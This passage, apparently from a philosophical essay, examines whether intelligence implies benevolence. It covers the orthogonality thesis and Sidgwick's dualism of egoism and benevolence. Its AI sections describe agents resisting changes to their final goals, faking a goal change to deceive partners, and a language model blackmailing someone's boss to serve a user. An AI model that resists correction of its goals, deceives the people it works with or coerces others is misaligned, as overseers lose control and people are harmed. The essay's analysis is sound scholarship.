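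Armstrong also describes how to build such agents. A person with a gun to his head will work intelligently at almost any task, so an engineer could combine the threatened worker and the gunman in one machine. The gunman part only needs to be clever enough to check whether the work is getting done and punish the worker part if it isn't. Alternatively, an engineer could connect an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that answers questions accurately, to a simpler machine with any goal. The simpler machine would query the oracle about the results of each possible action and choose the action that best served its goal.

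The oracle is the more convincing design, because anyone who rejects it has to explain why an accurate forecast would be available for some purposes but not others. Armstrong's design with the gunman works only for goals that a simple check can measure, such as the number of paperclips. No simple check can tell whether a lonely man's life is going better, so this design is better evidence that a clever agent could be indifferent to people than that one could care about them. However, clever and kind people already show that intelligence and care for others can go together.

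### Why an agent would protect its goals

Even if intelligence can serve any goal, an agent might reason its way to better goals as it became more intelligent. Bostrom thinks most agents would have a reason to resist changing their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains how this resistance works. An agent deciding whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing the old goal with the new one, and since it has not changed yet, it uses the old goal.

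For example, Sam and Grace play the four-player public goods game in separate groups, starting with 20 points each. Sam cares only about his own points, so he keeps them. Grace values a point held by anyone else half as much as one of her own, so she contributes all 20. Before playing, each can take a pill that would permanently give them the other's values. In both groups, the other three players will keep their points.

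| Judged by present values | Refuses the pill | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Sam (his own points) | Keeps: 20 | Gives: 10 |
| Grace (her points plus half of everyone else's) | Gives: 10 + 45 = 55 | Keeps: 20 + 30 = 50 |

Both refuse. Sam would lose 10 points by becoming generous. Grace would gain 10 for herself by becoming selfish, but the others would lose a total of 30, which she counts as a loss of 15. If Sam took the pill, he would be glad afterwards, because by his new values he would score 55 instead of 50. But he has to decide beforehand, when other people's points mean nothing to him. Being better at arithmetic would not change either decision, so the argument is as good a reason for Sam to stay selfish as for Grace to stay altruistic.

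Armstrong uses the same reasoning against the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals. This would have to happen even though designers who wanted a machine to share their own goal would do everything they could to prevent it.

The argument shows only that an agent has a reason to protect its goals, and it may still fail to do so. The argument also assumes the agent knows what its final goals are. Bostrom says people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. He also allows for exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become more compassionate, so Sam might have taken the pill if he had wished he were kinder.

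### Dewey on what ends cost

The American philosopher John Dewey held that people revise their ends as they learn what reaching them would require. Suppose a man sets out to become the richest farmer in his county. After two years he finds that he would have to work every Sunday and cheat his brother out of a field. The plan would succeed, so he has made no mistake about means, but thinking about how to reach his end has made him stop wanting it.

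Hume's followers can reply that the man already wanted his Sundays and his brother's friendship, and has discovered that he wants them more. This reply fits many cases, but if every change of heart counts as the discovery of an older desire, no change of heart could be evidence against Hume.

Bostrom describes a harder case, in which someone who does not particularly like children decides to have one, predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake. Valuing the child in this way gives her a new final goal. Bostrom suggests that she may already have wanted to become that kind of person, or to have the experiences of a parent. Even if she had no such wish, she acquires the new goal by living with the child rather than by reasoning.

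Dewey seems right that people who think carefully about how to get what they want often end up wanting something else. But this does not especially favour altruism. A volunteer who learns how many evenings the shelter needs may decide that she cares less about homeless people than she supposed. Dewey's point also does not show that every possible agent would revise its ends as people do, since Sam has no other want that becoming selfless would satisfy.

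### Could a cleverer machine question its goal?

Müller and Cannon, who gave the example of the Go-playing program, object to how writers on AI risk use the thesis. As Häggström sets it out, the argument they attack is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon reply that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, but they argue that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at nearly everything, including ethics. It would therefore also have reflective intelligence and could consider whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

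They say that anyone who still expects disaster must think that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, can but would not, would reflect but never revise their goals, or would revise them and still not act on the new ones. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, and he expects it to reflect on its final goals sometimes, though he is unsure how often. He thinks it would act on whatever goals it had but would rarely revise its final ones, because it would judge any new goal by the old one, as Sam does.

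Müller and Cannon also find it arbitrary to suppose that the Go program could work out that killing everybody would help it win, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that a machine can consider a statement without concluding that it is true. A cleverer machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the statement about promises is also false whenever keeping the promise wins no extra games.

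This answer is too quick, because "better" doesn't usually mean that. A burglar can say that honest work is better than burglary without claiming that it pays more. Häggström's argument is stronger when he gives the moral words a meaning independent of the machine's goal. Suppose that "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure". The machine could then work out, and even agree, that killing everyone would be bad, but it would still need some reason to care. So Müller and Cannon may be right that the machine would recognise and judge this correctly, but wrong that doing so would change what it did. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

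The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine built to make paperclips couldn't notice that protecting ecosystems is a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must always have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later admitted that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that agents can have fixed final goals, which is part of what he set out to defend.

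That assumption fits people poorly. Häggström thinks people change their goals because they lack clear insight into what they want, and he compares the single-minded machine to an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. But the addict may know exactly what he wants and still be right to doubt whether he should want it. Müller and Cannon are right that an intelligent agent can raise such doubts, but they have not shown that intelligence alone would lead every agent to resolve them in favour of other people.

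### Agents that gain by changing their goals

Sam refused to become generous because he would have ended with 10 fewer points. Suppose instead that the other three players will give if and only if they are sure that he will too. A promise wouldn't convince them, because they know that once their points were in the pot, he would end with 50 by keeping his and only 40 by giving. But if they watch him take the pill, everyone gives and he ends with 40, compared with 20 if he refuses. He therefore has a selfish reason to take the pill and stop being selfish.

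Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many cases like this for artificial agents. They expect an agent to change its goals if the change would serve its old goals, if it cares how others treat it, and if others can at least partly see what its goals are. Häggström's paper on Müller and Cannon gives an extreme example, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip-maker agrees because that will leave more paperclips than refusing.

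After taking the pill, Sam would be altruistic, because he would care about other people's points for their own sake, even though his reasons for taking it were selfish. An intelligent agent may therefore acquire real concern for others because it sees that this will benefit it. But it could also benefit from other changes. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that makes itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would both get nothing. Sam would also do better by secretly swallowing a fake pill, which would leave him with 50 points. Miller and colleagues expect agents to try such tricks and their partners to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

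These cases refute only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They don't refute the weaker claim that more or less any such combination can exist in *some* environment. An agent much more powerful than all the others would have little reason to change its goals to please them. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues argue that agents in ruthless competition might all end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for survival. That conclusion holds only if every agent has the same technology, dies if it falls slightly behind, and cannot agree with the others to limit the competition.

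### Evolved intelligence and its values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) disputes the thesis on biological grounds. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together, because an animal needs to know about whatever helps or harms it. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a sign that a berry may be poisonous. Animals notice food and danger and ignore most other things. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

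He thinks any intelligence in the real world needs values to pick out what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, which no computer could examine one by one. Everyday life offers even more possibilities. In his view, an agent that pursued a single goal and treated everything else as neutral would never finish working out what to do.

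Heylighen is right that an agent cannot consider everything, but the values that guide its attention need not be good. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, and they choose which to examine only to help them win. A pickpocket is just as selective when he notices an open handbag and not its owner's face. Heylighen also writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, so even if every evolved mind is full of values, many of those values may be selfish.

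Heylighen argues separately that the thesis does not apply to language models. They learn from human writing to predict plausible continuations of a text, and people mostly write down plans that their readers would find acceptable. A model therefore picks up common values along with common knowledge. If someone asked it to design a highly efficient paperclip factory, he thinks there would be no chance that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

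This is a good reason to expect such models to be familiar with human values, and often to follow them. It does not rule out models combining the same knowledge with other goals. Human writing also describes swindlers and murderers, often in detail. Heylighen accepts that developers must train models to refuse help with bombs. He also says that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. Such a model would be using its knowledge of people to serve a goal that somebody had given it.

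### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals *could* exist, not how common they are. A pack of cards could be in any order, but a new pack usually comes sorted by suit because the factory packs it that way. Similarly, how often intelligence goes with altruism depends on the processes that produce intelligent agents.

Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligent machine that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This is a separate claim about engineering, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't support. Heylighen's account of how language models learn gives some reason to doubt the claim for machines trained on human writing.

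The thesis also does not support Armstrong's conclusion that we cannot presume an agent will be moral just because it is highly intelligent. Suppose that 990 out of every 1,000 highly intelligent agents were altruistic, compared with 500 out of every 1,000 less intelligent ones. The ten exceptions would show that high intelligence can go with selfish goals, as the thesis says. But anyone who knew only that an agent was highly intelligent would have good reason to expect it to be altruistic.

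## Can reasoning alone show that selfishness is a mistake?

Häggström's argument would be in doubt if intelligent agents were bound to discover an objective morality and obey it. Some philosophers have tried to show that an intelligent agent could at least discover it. They argue that selfishness rests on a mistake in reasoning, like thinking that 51 is a prime number. If so, anyone who reasoned well enough would notice the mistake, whatever she wanted.

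Arguments that reason alone can show selfishness to be a mistake are aimed at the rational egoist, who holds that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for that person. She may agree that she is unkind, and that others would be better off if she changed her mind, and still see no reason to change it. The argument therefore has to start from something she already accepts. Thomas Nagel starts from her concern for her own future, Alan Gewirth from the fact that she acts for purposes, and Peter Singer from her need to justify herself to other people.

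### The consistent egoist

Some egoists are easy to refute. A man who thinks everybody ought to serve his interests needs to say what is so special about him, and he will probably struggle. A consistent egoist thinks that everyone, herself included, has most reason to pursue their own good, so she isn't claiming to be special.

*Three Methods and a Dualism* (Skorupski, 2001) describes how the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick came to see the strength of this position. Sidgwick admired Kant's principle that whatever is right for one person must be right for everyone in similar circumstances. He thought it certainly true, but he realised that a rational egoist could accept it too.

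A selfish person can even think that other people have good reason to do things that would harm her. A chess player may see that her opponent's best move is to take her rook, and still hope he overlooks it. She is not contradicting herself, because thinking he has a reason to take the rook does not commit her to wanting him to take it.

Egoism may be false even if an argument fails to show that the egoist contradicts himself. A man who believes that the earth is flat, and that every photograph of it from space is a forgery, may never contradict himself either.

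### Nagel on the future and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel begins with prudence. Suppose a woman of 30 knows that she will need money at 70 but feels no concern about it now. A follower of Hume would say that she has no reason to save unless saving would serve some desire she already has. Nagel thinks she has a reason simply because she will need the money. He then argues that other people's needs give her reasons in much the same way:

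1. If she will have a reason to want something later, she has a reason to prepare for it now.
2. This is because the present is only one time among others, all equally real.
3. She is likewise only one person among others, all equally real.
4. So if somebody else has a reason to want something, such as relief from pain, she has a reason to help bring it about.

Nagel gets from step 3 to step 4 by pointing out that people can think about themselves from the outside. A walker with a stone in her shoe thinks she has a reason to get it out, so she accepts that something justifies wanting it out. She can also describe her situation impersonally, as a certain person having a stone in her shoe. Nagel argues that she must be able to make the same judgement from this point of view, including what the stone justifies wanting. Otherwise she would be treating herself as real in a way that nobody else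 is, a fault he compares to solipsism. But if the stone justifies wanting relief for that person, whoever she is, it gives everyone a reason to want that relief.

The egoist rejects this step. Looking at the scene from outside, she makes the same judgement as before, that the walker has a reason to get the stone out. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it is a reason only for a particular person, and agent-neutral if it is a reason for everybody. Eight parents watching a race may each have a reason to want their own child to win. Anyone can recognise all eight reasons from outside, but it doesn't follow that each parent has a reason to want all eight children to win.

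The comparison with time does not show that selfishness is a mistake. The woman of 30 may live through her own old age but never her neighbour's. The egoist thinks this difference matters, and she can think so without believing that her neighbour is any less real.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel later accepted that many reasons are agent-relative, but he still held that everyone has a reason to want a person's pain to stop. This is plausible, since few people who see a stranger trapped under a car think her pain matters only to her. But it is a claim about pain, and someone who denies it may be wrong without being inconsistent.

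### Gewirth on purposes and rights

Gewirth's argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), does not depend on any comparison between persons and times. It concerns what every agent has to think when she acts:

1. I act for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I cannot act for any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, and other people ought at least not to take them away.
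5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

An agent who has accepted step 5 can hardly reject step 6, because if being an agent is enough to give her the right, every agent has it. Critics have mostly attacked step 4, which infers a right from a need.

Suppose Vera and Tom get stuck on a mountain overnight with one sleeping bag, and whoever goes without it will probably freeze. Vera needs the bag to be able to do anything tomorrow. If she is an egoist, she will try to keep it. But she doesn't have to think that Tom ought to let her, because he needs it just as much and has just as good a reason to try to take it.

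Gewirth answers that if Vera denies that Tom ought to leave her the bag, she has to accept that he may take it, which conflicts with her belief that she must have it. But "must" here means only that her purposes depend on the bag, and "may" means only that Tom has no reason to leave it, so both can be true. Vera might tell Tom that she has a right to the bag if she thought it would persuade him, but she wouldn't have to believe it.

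Gewirth thought that people's rights to well-being also oblige others to rescue them when the rescuers can do so without comparable sacrifice. His argument would have proved this if it had worked, but it needs the premise that one agent's needs give other agents reasons to act, which the egoist has never accepted.

### Singer on justifying oneself to others

Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), begins with people who live in groups and have to defend their conduct to one another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

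1. A person who wants to justify her conduct to her group cannot just say that it benefits her. She has to give reasons that the others could accept.
2. Reasons of this kind are disinterested, so they give her interests no extra weight for being hers.
3. Her group is itself only one group among many, so its members' interests deserve no extra weight either.
4. So an ethical decision gives equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects.

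Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who start reasoning to settle a quarrel with a neighbour may reach conclusions that go further than they intended. Whether people's moral concern has widened in this way is a question for historians.

An egoist can stay off the escalator of reason. She may see no need to justify herself, especially if nobody is watching or she is powerful enough to ignore complaints. When she needs other people's agreement, she can appeal to their interests instead of offering impartial reasons. For example, a factory owner who wants the neighbours to put up with the noise can offer them jobs.

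Even someone who wants to justify herself may not reach step 4. For example, parents could all accept a rule that lets each of them put their own child first. The rule is impartial because it gives every parent the same permission, but a father who follows it does not give all children's interests equal weight. Singer therefore needs the further premise that interests matter equally no matter whose they are.

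### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published 1874), did not try to derive this premise from anything else. He thought that some principles are self-evident, so that anyone who understands them properly can see they are true. Such a principle must be clear and precise, really self-evident, consistent with all other truths, and agreed on by experts. Most everyday moral rules fail these tests. The duty to keep promises, for example, looks certain until someone asks whether it covers promises made under threat, promises to the dead, or promises made before circumstances changed.

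Sidgwick thought that the principle of rational benevolence passes. It holds that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, so a reasonable person should aim at everyone's good and not only her own. Because he took happiness to be the only ultimate good, this principle made him a utilitarian, someone who thinks people ought to bring about the greatest total happiness.

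The principle gives Sidgwick an argument against one kind of egoist. If a man says that his own happiness is good, meaning that the universe is better for containing it, he has to explain why equal happiness in someone else would not improve the universe just as much. But Sidgwick admits in his last chapter that a more careful egoist can avoid this argument by declining to call his happiness a part of universal good and saying only that it is the reasonable thing for *him* to aim at.

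Sidgwick took this seriously. He thought the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", because each person is concerned with the quality of her own existence in a way that she is not with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should not affect a person's ultimate aim. He added that someone might find benevolence self-evident and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness for any other end. Sidgwick held this view himself and said it was, on the whole, the view of common sense.

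Believing both principles would cause no trouble if the same act always satisfied both. Sidgwick concluded that legal penalties, other people's disapproval and a guilty conscience are not enough to make duty and happiness coincide. Orsi (2008) explains in *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* that Sidgwick thought only a just God could prevent the conflict, presumably by ensuring that nobody ended up worse off for doing her duty.

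Sidgwick thought that without such a guarantee, people could not settle the conflict by reasoning. Skorupski quotes his conclusion that practical reason, "being divided against itself, would cease to be a motive on either side". A person would then act on whichever non-rational impulse was stronger.

This is the dualism of practical reason, which Skelton (2025) defines in *Sidgwick's Ethics* as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". "Coordinate" means that neither ranks above the other. On Skelton's reading, when the two requirements conflict, a person will break one of them whatever she does. The dualism therefore goes beyond the familiar thought that self-interest and other people's interests both matter and have to be balanced.

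Skorupski shows that it is hard to state the dualism without contradiction. If the egoist's principle is that *only* a person's own good gives her reasons, and the utilitarian's is that *only* the general good does, the two principles contradict each other, and not even a just God could make both true. If each kind of good instead gives her *a* reason, Sidgwick's despair was unfounded, because she can weigh one against the other, as people weigh price against quality.

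Orsi proposes that both are principles about what a person has most reason to do, all things considered. They are logically compatible but conflict whenever they favour different acts, which fits Sidgwick's hope that God might reconcile them. But under Sidgwick's own tests, self-evident truths cannot conflict, so, as Orsi points out, the conflict shows that at least one of the principles is not self-evident, though not which one.

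### Fred and the grenade

Skorupski describes a case in which the two principles clearly diverge. Fred and his comrades are defending a post against an evil enemy when a grenade lands among them. Fred has the best chance of living if he runs away and the next best if he drops to the ground. If he throws himself on the grenade, he will die but save the most people. He knows that the others will neither run nor cover the grenade.

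Suppose there are five men in the post, including Fred, and their chances are these:

| What Fred does | Fred's chance of living | Each comrade's chance | Survivors on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs away | 90% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Drops to the ground | 60% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Covers the grenade | 0% | 90% | 3.6 |

Fred's comrades do worst if he runs, because the enemy is more likely to overrun a post with a man missing. He should run if he has most reason to do what is best for himself, and cover the grenade if everyone's life counts equally. Neither principle supports dropping to the ground, which is what most people would do.

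A compromise might support dropping. Suppose Fred may count his own life as worth three times as much as anyone else's. Running then scores 2.7 for him and 1.2 for the others, a total of 3.9. Dropping scores 1.8 and 2.4, a total of 4.2, and covering the grenade still scores 3.6. So he should drop, but this depends on the weight he gives his own life. If that weight is below two, he should cover the grenade, and if it is above four, he should run.

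Fred cannot work out how much weight to give his own life just by reasoning about the grenade. Someone who proposes a weight of three has to explain to the utilitarian why Fred's life should count for more than one, and to the egoist why his comrades' lives should count at all. The compromise may well be closer to what most people believe, but it needs as much defence as the principles it was meant to reconcile.

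### Ranking the two principles

Skorupski thinks Fred had most reason to cover the grenade, although he had no moral obligation to. If Fred had more reason to drop, his sacrifice, however brave, rested on a mistake, and Skorupski finds this hard to believe.

Skorupski supports his view with an account of where reasons come from. When someone does Fred a kindness, Fred has reason to feel grateful, and therefore reason to say thank you. Skorupski thinks self-interest works similarly. A person's good is whatever she has reason to desire, which gives her reason to pursue it. He argues that only the impartial principle belongs to pure practical reason, which does not depend on any particular feeling. He adds that a reason to thank someone gives way when the general good requires silence, but need not when silence would merely suit the person who owes the thanks.

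This may be a good account of gratitude, but it does not show that self-interest must give way to the general good, because a reason that comes by way of desire could still be the stronger one. Skorupski says that he can speak only for himself about what happens when the two conflict, so an egoist can also speak for himself and give a different answer.

The philosopher Roger Crisp devised a case that casts doubt on the dualism itself. Someone has to choose between two doors. Door A will give her a minor twinge in her leg. Door B will cause her no pain, but a stranger she cannot see will suffer an extremely painful electric shock. It seems obvious that she ought to choose door A. But if self-interest and benevolence had equal standing in every conflict, there would be no answer to which door she ought to choose.

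Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, considers two ways out of this difficulty suggested by the philosopher Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl, who believes that moral and self-interested reasons cannot be compared in strength. The first is that choosing door B may also be bad for the person who chooses it, because people with such a character tend to have worse lives. Both kinds of reason would then favour door A, so they would not conflict. The second is that a person who could choose door B without guilt or any other harm to herself may be so unlike us that we should not trust our judgement about her.

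Hambly doubts both. If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, someone who forgets the stranger at once has avoided a twinge and lost nothing. If we shouldn't trust our judgement that such a person ought to choose door A, it is unclear why we should trust Sagdahl's view that the person has at least sufficient reason to choose it.

Hambly is also broadly sympathetic to Derek Parfit's reply to Sidgwick. Sidgwick described two points of view, one from which a person considers herself an independent whole and another from which she is part of a larger one. Parfit answered that she can compare the reasons found in these two ways from her actual point of view, without needing a third that favours neither. He thought a point of view only helps a person notice reasons, as climbing a hill helps her notice a river. Once she has noticed them, she can ask which are stronger.

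These are good grounds for doubting that self-interest and benevolence tie in every conflict. But they do not refute the strict egoist, who says that the stranger's shock gives the chooser no reason to act. Most of us find that incredible, and it may well be false, but we judge it false by thinking about the shock, not by finding a contradiction. The doors example also does not help Fred, who has far more to lose than a twinge.

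### Evolution as a tiebreaker

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (who also wrote *The Expanding Circle*) try to resolve the dualism in another way. They ask why people find each principle convincing.

In 2006, Sharon Street published a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief lacks support because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. She argued that natural selection has shaped people's values, and that it would have favoured those that helped our ancestors to survive and have children, whether or not they were true. If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to believe them.

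The blog post *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) sets out their reply to Street's argument. They accept that it undermines many moral beliefs, but deny that it undermines belief in universal benevolence. Someone who cared as much about strangers as about herself and her family would probably have left fewer descendants, so natural selection cannot have favoured this belief directly. They suggest that people reached it by reasoning. Natural selection favoured the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and the same ability lets people do advanced mathematics and, they argue, grasp moral truths. They think evolution could not have given us the useful parts of this ability without the rest.

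We would expect natural selection to produce the belief that a person should put her own good first. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore conclude that this explanation undermines egoism but not benevolence. If they are right, reason supports only impartiality.

Their argument depends on the claim that a belief is more likely to be true if it did not help our ancestors survive. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* objects that if belief in benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability, we can explain the belief without supposing that it is true. It is hard to see how astrology, for example, could have helped our remote ancestors to have children. Drawing up a horoscope takes careful calculation, and people worked out astrology with the same general abilities that they use in astronomy, but it is still false.

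De Lazari-Radek and Singer also seem to be arguing against the wrong view. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that evolution may well explain why people give priority to themselves and their relatives, but the rational egoist holds that each person has reason to promote *only* her own good. Complete egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close communities our ancestors lived in, and a mother who fed her baby only when it suited her would have left few descendants. If anything, Kahane says, evolution probably explains why most people reject egoism.

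Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with the article it discusses, agrees that natural selection would have favoured neither pure egoism nor pure benevolence. If so, egoism is at least as safe from evolutionary debunking as benevolence. He adds that even if some bias towards oneself helped people survive, this need not discredit egoism, since arithmetic also helps people survive and that is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

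### Whether pain is bad

Kahane's main objection would apply even if evolution did explain egoism and not benevolence. The principle of benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good impartially, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. To act on it, we need a further belief, such as the belief that pain is bad for the person who feels it.

Hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would not have had many offspring. If an evolutionary origin is enough to undermine egoism, it must also undermine this belief, and then a perfectly benevolent person would not know how to benefit anyone. Views about the good life that evolution explains less easily might survive, such as the view that it consists in solitary contemplation of deep truths. But Singer has spent much of his career arguing that suffering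 matters, so those views would not help him much.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipate part of the problem. They say that if evolution can explain belief in every theory of what is good for people, then no theory has the advantage of being immune to debunking, but some theory may still be true. Kahane replies that this misunderstands what a debunking argument does. If the members of a cult disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that he brainwashed them all, they should stop believing that he is great unless they find other evidence, rather than resume their disagreement on equal terms.

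De Lazari-Radek and Singer could defend the belief that pain is bad in three ways, but each also helps the egoist. They could say that people can confirm by careful reasoning what evolution already led them to believe, but Sidgwick thought that careful reasoning confirmed egoism too. They could say that it is legitimate to start from our firmest convictions, including the conviction that pain is bad, but other people are just as firmly convinced that they may put themselves or their children first. Or they could give up moral realism, so that a value no longer has to match any independent truth. That would remove Street's problem, but it would also remove their reason for dismissing egoism.

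Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also concludes that evolution undermines both principles or neither. He argues that benevolence is as open to debunking as egoism, partly because of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people mostly judge by feeling and find reasons afterwards. More importantly, he thinks debunking is irrelevant on the view of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer share with Sidgwick. According to Crisp, they accept that a fundamental moral belief can have a cause and still be rational. If this protects benevolence from debunking, it should protect egoism too.

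Kahane and Andes seem right that evolution does not break the tie. Even a successful debunking argument would show only that Sidgwick and others lack the justification they thought they had for egoism, not that egoism is false. Similarly, the cult members' discovery does not show that their leader is a fool.

### Whether egoism depends on a doubtful idea of the self

Crisp used to defend a dualism much like Sidgwick's. He now finds egoism the weaker of the two principles, for reasons that have little to do with evolution.

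Crisp compares two choices. In the first, a person can produce more happiness or less, and everything else is the same, including any injustice involved. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to produce more. In the second, either he does better and an innocent stranger does worse, or the reverse, and again everything else is equal. He feels less sure that he has a reason to favour himself here. He would also be readier to call the people of an imaginary planet irrational if they threw happiness away for no reason than if they sacrificed themselves for others without considering who benefited.

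Crisp's example is awkward for the strict egoist, who thinks that only her own good gives her reasons to act. Suppose she could cure a stranger's toothache by pressing a button, with no loss to herself. On her view, she has no more reason to press it than to leave it alone, which is very hard to believe. But a person can accept that she should press the button and still think that her own good counts for much more than a stranger's when pressing it would require a sacrifice. So the example counts against egoists who give other people no weight, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should get.

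Crisp's other reason concerns personal identity. Sidgwick rested the egoist's case on the distinction between individuals, but Parfit doubted that this distinction is very deep. In his view, someone remains the same person over time because her experiences are connected, for instance when she remembers last summer or carries out a plan she made in May, and not because she has a soul. Parfit wrote that when he came to believe this, the difference between his life and other people's seemed smaller.

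If Parfit was right about identity, Nagel's comparison between other times and other people looks stronger. The woman of 30 may share few memories or plans with herself at 70, so the difference between her own old age and her neighbour's may be smaller than she supposed. But as Crisp notes, an egoist could accept everything Parfit says about identity and still want her own series of connected experiences to go as well as possible. Someone could also respond to Nagel's comparison by caring less about her own old age without caring any more about her neighbour.

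Crisp also takes seriously a more radical view, similar to one in Buddhism, on which there are moments of consciousness but no lasting selves. If that were true, it would be hard to say what an egoist would aim at. But Crisp recognises that we would probably have to give up talk of actions and reasons as well. A utilitarian could still say that the world would be better with less suffering, but not that anyone had a reason to reduce it. In any case, Crisp thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement on these questions, because others who are just as competent disagree with them.

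### If the dualism stands

None of these arguments shows that a consistent egoist has made a mistake that better reasoning would reveal. The strict version of her view is hard to believe, especially when she could help somebody without losing anything. But those who reject it rely on judgements about pain and other people that she does not share and can deny without contradicting herself.

Suppose Sidgwick was right that reason supports both principles equally. A perfect reasoner in Fred's position would know exactly how each act would affect him and his comrades. He would recognise that covering the grenade was altruistic and running was selfish, and he would understand the case for each, but he could not conclude which he ought to do on the whole. In the same situation, one such reasoner could run and another could cover the grenade without either making an error. They would differ in their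 impulses, roughly as Hume would have predicted.

Greater intelligence could still reduce the number of conflicts. A quicker thinker might see that he had time to kick the grenade into a ditch, which would be better for everyone, including himself. But quick thinking would not help him choose what to do if there were no ditch.

The dualism also does not make every goal equally reasonable. Suppose a farmer burns down his neighbour's barn out of spite, knowing that he will go to prison and that nobody will gain. His act is bad for him and for people generally, so it violates both of Sidgwick's principles. Hume would not have called the farmer's wish contrary to reason, but Sidgwick could say that the farmer had acted unreasonably. He could not say the same of a man who burned down the barn for the insurance money and was sure to get away with it.

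If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right after all, the insurance fraud is contrary to reason too. But they would have refuted a theory about what people have reason to do, and most selfish people hold no such theory. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* points out that someone who stops believing she ought to put herself first may sensibly keep doing it, because she still wants to survive and prosper.

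## Would an agent that knew what was right want to do it?

Suppose an argument convinced a selfish woman that she ought to help other people when it costs her little. She might start helping, or she might agree with every step and keep her money. What she did would depend on whether judging an act to be right brings any wish to do it. Philosophers have argued about this using the examples of psychopaths and imaginary machines far more intelligent than people.

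### Three conditions

Müller and Cannon expected a superintelligent machine to work out that killing everyone to win at Go would be wrong. Häggström thinks we could count on this discovery to stop the machine only if three claims were all true:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

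He calls the third claim moral internalism, but philosophers usually use that name for the weaker claim that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings *some* motivation, or some reason, to do it. A man who thinks he ought to visit his mother in hospital may want to go and still go fishing instead.

Even if moral truths existed, they would not affect the machine if nobody could discover them. The machine might also discover them and not care, much as an atheist may know when Catholics are supposed to fast without feeling any need to fast.

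Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. The second condition alone is demanding, because if a consistent egoist is wrong about morality, she would need more than consistency to find out.

Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a true morality that requires everyone to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that obeyed this morality would have strong reason to turn us into something that produced more. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would keep the Milky Way for people and use about a hundred billion other galaxies to produce pleasure. But a machine perfectly moral by this standard would not agree unless somebody forced it to.

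*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) reports support for the argument's premises among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 44.80% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all moved to do it. The survey did not ask whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says few philosophers now deny it.

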